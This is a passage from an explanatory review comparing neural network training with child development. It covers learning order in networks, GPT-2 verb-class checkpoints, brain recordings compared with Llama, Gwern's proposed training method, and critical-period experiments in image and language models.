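| What all four items share | 2.65 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
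| Canary against salmon | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Oak against rose | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

With a hidden layer, a pattern passes through two sets of weights, and how fast each set grows depends on the size of the other. While a pattern is still weak, it therefore grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on s. Broad distinctions have a larger s because more properties vary with them. Without a hidden layer, the network learns all the patterns at about the same time. Smaller starting weights delay the appearance of a pattern without slowing its rise, so learning appears to happen in stages.

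The theory also explains a kind of temporary error. Children sometimes believe things that nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. In the network, three patterns contribute to the prediction that a salmon can fly. The pattern common to all four items adds 0.25, because one item in four flies. The animal pattern adds another 0.25, because half the animals fly, and the pattern that separates the canary from the salmon subtracts 0.5. These sum to 0, but the prediction first rises to about 0.38 because the network learns the two broader patterns earlier. This error doesn't occur in a network without a hidden layer.

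Until the network learns the pattern that separates canaries from salmon, its hidden layer represents the two animals almost identically. Its code for animals is general partly because it doesn't yet distinguish one animal from another. This is a weaker form of abstraction than encoding "animal" in the same way for two animals that the network does distinguish.

People don't always learn broad distinctions first. At the ages when psychologists usually test naming, people learn "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues show that their networks can also learn the middle level first, but only if categories at that level differ unusually strongly. In the artificial grammars described earlier, transformers learned the lower, word-level rules before the more abstract ones. If people and networks learn distinctions in the same order, that is therefore evidence that both respond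 to the same structure in their data, but much weaker evidence about how either represents that structure.

### Classes of verbs before individual verbs

Researchers disagree about whether children learning verbs acquire general or specific knowledge first. On the usage-based view, children store particular phrases they have heard and generalise from them later. Its supporters point out that young children often use a verb only with the nouns and sentence patterns they have heard it with. Others argue that children form general categories early. This would explain why children can work out roughly what a made-up verb means from the structure of a sentence, and why they say things like "you can't happy me".

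In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) tested which account better describes a language model. They used 103 verbs from four classes and 450 checkpoints of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Verbs such as "give" and "sell" take a recipient after "to", while verbs of motion such as "go" and "walk" take a destination. The other two classes, which include "speak" and "spray", take "with". At each checkpoint, the model read real sentences up to the recipient, destination or other noun, and predicted the next word.

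The researchers averaged these predictions for each verb and compared pairs of verbs using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. If the model learned verbs one at a time, "give" and "sell" should have diverged before the classes separated. Instead, the giving verbs separated from the motion verbs about 50 training steps before verbs within either class began to differ. For the two classes that take "with", differences between the classes and within them appeared at the same time. Verbs within a class then kept diverging until training ended at step 400,000.

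This order does not follow from the text alone. Jian and Manning built a comparison model that counted the words that appeared with each verb. It picked up differences between individual giving verbs first, and separated giving verbs from motion verbs only after it had counted much more text. Saxe and colleagues' theory may explain the contrast. The difference between giving and motion affects dozens of verbs at once, so a network trained by small corrections should learn it before the peculiarities of "sell".

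The 50-step lead is less certain than the general pattern because the two measures differ in sensitivity. The class measure statistically compares a verb with dozens of others, so it can detect a tiny but consistent difference. The measure for individual verbs is a rise in average divergence, which may have to be larger to be visible. This difference in sensitivity would not explain the clear separation between classes in the early checkpoints, or the different behaviour of the counting model.

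A second experiment partly supports the usage-based view. GPT-2 learned relative clauses, such as "the person that they sold the land to", at different times for different classes of verb. The change appeared at about step 950 for the typical verb in the "speak" class and at about step 1,900 for the typical giving verb. The model's early categories were therefore broader than single verbs but narrower than a general rule for relative clauses.

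The study compared the model's output with the predictions of theories about children. It did not test any children or measure the model's representations. Jian and Manning used one small architecture and one language, and they note that models of other sizes could behave differently.

Some evidence from finished models suggests the opposite. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025), a survey of research that follows networks through training, describes an experiment with made-up adjectives. A language model turned "friquish" into "friquishness", apparently by analogy with words like "selfish" rather than by a grammatical rule. Kendiukhov concludes that language models generalise mainly by analogy with stored examples. But a finished model can't show which kind of knowledge came first, and the two can coexist, as they did in Houghton and colleagues'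 models.

### Recordings from inside children's brains

Kendiukhov also claims in the review that analysis of model checkpoints reveals a progression from child-like language features to ones that researchers can identify only in the adult brain. The study cited for this claim compared the same models before and after full training, not at successive checkpoints. Evidence of such a progression would support the analogy much more strongly than a shared order of learning, because it would concern representations directly.

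Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain*, recorded brain activity from more than 7,400 electrodes implanted to monitor severe epilepsy in 46 French speakers aged 2 to 46. The participants listened to an audiobook of *Le Petit Prince* for an average of 40 minutes. The researchers fitted linear models that predicted brain activity from the features of each word, or the features from brain activity.

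They began with features that linguists had defined, and could decode speech sounds about equally well in all three age groups (2–5, 6–11, and 12 or over). Word properties, such as frequency and part of speech, were harder to decode in the youngest group than in either older group. The two older groups did not differ significantly.

The researchers repeated the analysis with activations from Llama 3.1, a text model, and wav2vec 2.0, a speech model. They could decode Llama's representations better in both older groups than in the youngest. Training also improved the match with brain activity more in the older groups. For wav2vec, decoding did not clearly vary with age.

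In Evanson and colleagues' study, training Llama improved the prediction of brain activity in every age group, including the youngest, and the age difference appeared by ages 6–11 rather than in adulthood. These results support a more modest claim than the paper's conclusion that Llama learns representations found only in the oldest participants. The significant differences for Llama had p-values between 0.019 and 0.041, which is moderate evidence given how many comparisons the study made.

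The age difference also came from the brains, because every participant's recordings were compared with the same trained model. Older brains contained more decodable information about words, so any set of features that describes words well should match them better than it matches younger brains. The linguists' hand-made features did. The result shows that training gives Llama information about words, but not that Llama passes through a stage resembling a young child's brain.

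A generally weaker signal in younger children could produce part of this result. Suppose an untrained model scores 0.02 in the older group and a trained one scores 0.05. If scores from younger children were half as high for any reason, such as poorer attention, they would be 0.01 and 0.025. The benefit of training would then fall from 0.03 to 0.015, even if the two groups' brains represented the same things. The similar decoding of speech sounds across ages counts against this explanation, but a study of 46 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

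Other studies do use real checkpoints. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) followed OLMo 2 7B and two Pythia models through training. A difference in how well the models predicted activity in the left and right halves of the brain emerged as they learned grammar, but its timing did not match their progress in arithmetic. The same paper describes a 2025 study in which the vision model DINOv3 first came to resemble early sensory areas of the brain and needed more training data to resemble higher-level ones. The higher-level areas also mature later in children, which suggests a parallel with development. But the study's result is an order of brain regions, and testing the developmental claim would require comparing the checkpoints with people of different ages.

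### Very large networks and long childhoods

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, uses the analogy to propose a different way of training models. Gwern suggests that a brain resembles an extremely large network that learns from little data at a very high learning rate, so each correction is large. These corrections would repeatedly knock the network out of solutions based on memorised details. It would perform badly for a long time and remember few examples, but eventually reach a solution that generalises much better. Gwern rates the idea as "unlikely".

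The model for this process is grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to solve new ones. Gwern also cites cyclical learning rates, where a network's errors increase sharply when the rate rises and often drop to a new low when it falls. The essay compares this with children who make many mistakes with sarcasm before they master it.

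Several other facts about development fit the proposal. Children seem to advance in spurts, and intelligent animals tend to have long childhoods. Adults remember little of their early years, even though those years shaped their abilities. Some savants, by contrast, memorise whole books but struggle with abstraction. Gwern compares this to the behaviour of current language models.

These facts do not test the proposal, because Gwern devised it to explain them. Each also has other possible explanations. A long childhood might give an animal time to learn from its elders, and early memories might fade because the brain's memory systems are still maturing.

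Under this proposal, larger models would become more like brains only if they were also trained by a different method. Gwern observes that larger language models memorise more of their training text, whereas children forget most of what they experience.

A rough calculation supports that distinction. In the formula that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla models, one part of the loss falls with parameter count to the power 0.34 and another falls with data to the power 0.28. When a model and its data are in the best balance, the first part is 0.28/0.34, or about 82%, of the second. An infinitely large model would have no loss from limited size, so it could match the same total with

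1.82^(−1/0.28) ≈ 12%

of the data. Llama 3.1 trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, while Evanson and colleagues put a child's needs at a few million words. Under standard training, extra size would therefore close only a tiny part of the gap. Gwern's answer is that the formula would not apply to the new training method.

Gwern proposes testing the idea on arithmetic, by setting aside the hardest problems and comparing how quickly errors on them fall under different training schedules. The new method could do worse for a long time and still end up with the lower error. If its error started four times as high but fell with training to the power 0.5 instead of 0.3, it would catch up after about 1,000 times as much training. This makes the idea hard to refute, because its supporters could say that any failed run was too short. A more distinctive prediction is that a small image classifier trained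 for long enough on such a schedule would resist images altered to mislead it.

### Why a checkpoint is not an age

A network's stages of learning can appear to match a child's simply because both improve. Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly at step 1,000 and 90% at step 10,000, while children reach the same scores at ages three and five. We can pair step 1,000 with age three and step 10,000 with age five, then stretch the time between them until the curves coincide. This works for any two curves that rise steadily through the same scores.

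The order in which several skills are learned is a better test, because stretching time can't change it, but the test is weak if there are only a few skills. In Jian and Manning's study, GPT-2 first learned which verbs take an object, then the verb classes, then relative clauses, an order they consider consistent with theories of child development. Three skills have only six possible orders, so a random order would match one time in six. With five skills, it would match one time in 120.

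Even a reliable match can have more than one cause. Jian and Manning point out that more common constructions might simply come first. *Language acquisition* (2023), by Evanson, Lakretz and King, had earlier compared language models with 54 children aged 18 months to 6 years. According to Jian and Manning, that study found a similar order, but the skills improved gradually and in parallel. Its tests relied on subject-verb agreement, so whether a model seems to pass through stages may depend on the test. Measurements of very young children can also be noisy and incomplete.

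A model's abilities often don't match those of a child of any single age. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) describes tests in which GPT-4o came close to human performance at understanding intentions, which children typically can't do before six or seven. It failed badly at working out how a scene looks from another person's position, which some children can do at three. Larger models did no better than smaller ones on such tests of perspective.

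Luo and colleagues argue that children build complex abilities on simpler ones, while language models can acquire complex abilities without that foundation. The GPT-4o result fits this claim, but the two tests differ in how much they depend on vision. A model could have learned a lot about intentions from text and still have trouble interpreting an image. Many developmental psychologists have also abandoned the idea of strict stages, because studies disagree about the ages at which children acquire each ability.

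Treating a larger model as an older child is also a problem because a child remains the same learner while growing, whereas a larger model is usually a separate network trained from new random weights. If parameters correspond to connections between brain cells, their number even changes in the opposite direction, since people have the most connections in childhood and lose many of them later.

Children and language models also learn from very different experience. Developers train most language models to predict text from a fixed collection. Children see, hear and touch things, choose some of what they explore, and learn from people who respond to them. Children also meet simple situations before complicated ones, whereas developers usually shuffle the training text. Even if a child and a model develop the same ability, any of these differences could have changed the representation behind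 it.

An analogy can still suggest what to look for. A child's belief that worms have bones might lead a researcher to ask whether a network temporarily gives one animal the properties of another. The researcher could then test this at successive checkpoints, as Saxe and colleagues did in their theoretical network. Because the evidence would come from measuring the network, the answer would stand even if children made the mistake for a different reason.

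### Experiments that change the training

In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (August 2026) set out what comparisons between models and people need to support an explanation. Researchers should adapt the task so that people and models do the same thing, and state in advance which property of the model corresponds to the human measurement. They should then compare the results and test which features of the model are necessary for the match.

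A match between models and people can disappear when it is measured differently. For example, a common way to predict reading times is to assume that people read a word more slowly if a model assigns it a low probability, but larger models do not necessarily give better predictions.

Shah and colleagues regard similarities between learning curves as correlational evidence. To find shared mechanisms, they call for experiments that change a model's training, the order of its data or its architecture, and check whether development changes as a theory predicts. Some experiments described earlier take this approach. For example, when researchers imitated the development of human vision during training, image classifiers relied more on shape. Similar tests could be run in the BabyLM challenge, which limits training text to roughly the amount a child encounters.

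Such experiments are well suited to studying critical periods, which are stages when an experience has lasting effects that it would not have later. Children who have cataracts early in life can have poor vision even after doctors remove the cataracts, and people usually find it harder to learn a second language after childhood. Kendiukhov's review states that language models likewise become less able to acquire new abilities as training progresses, but for this claim it cites only a 1997 paper on language development in people.

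In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Achille, Rovere and Soatto tested whether image classifiers have critical periods. They trained networks first on blurred images, then on sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the damage was permanent, and the error on new images rose from about 6% to about 18%. Starting with upside-down images caused no lasting harm. The network had a critical period for fine detail but not for orientation, even though it does not mature biologically.

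Language models, by contrast, did not have the difficulty that people have when they start learning a second language late. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024), by Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, varied when models began to learn a second language. This difficulty appeared only when the researchers added a penalty, partway through training, that made established weights harder to change.

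These experiments are more informative than matching curves because the researchers controlled the cause. The image classifiers show that experience alone can create a critical period, and the language models show that learning one language first need not make a second one harder to learn. Reducing a model's flexibility with the penalty was enough to produce the human pattern, but this doesn't establish that the same loss causes the pattern in people, where changes in motivation and daily contact with a language could also contribute.

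Both studies judged the effect mainly by how well the models performed, which leaves open how early experience changes abstraction. A model that learns a second language late might reuse the directions it already has for meaning, or it might build separate ones and perform equally well. Researchers could distinguish these cases by training a probe on the first language and testing it on the second, in models that differ only in when they began learning the second language.
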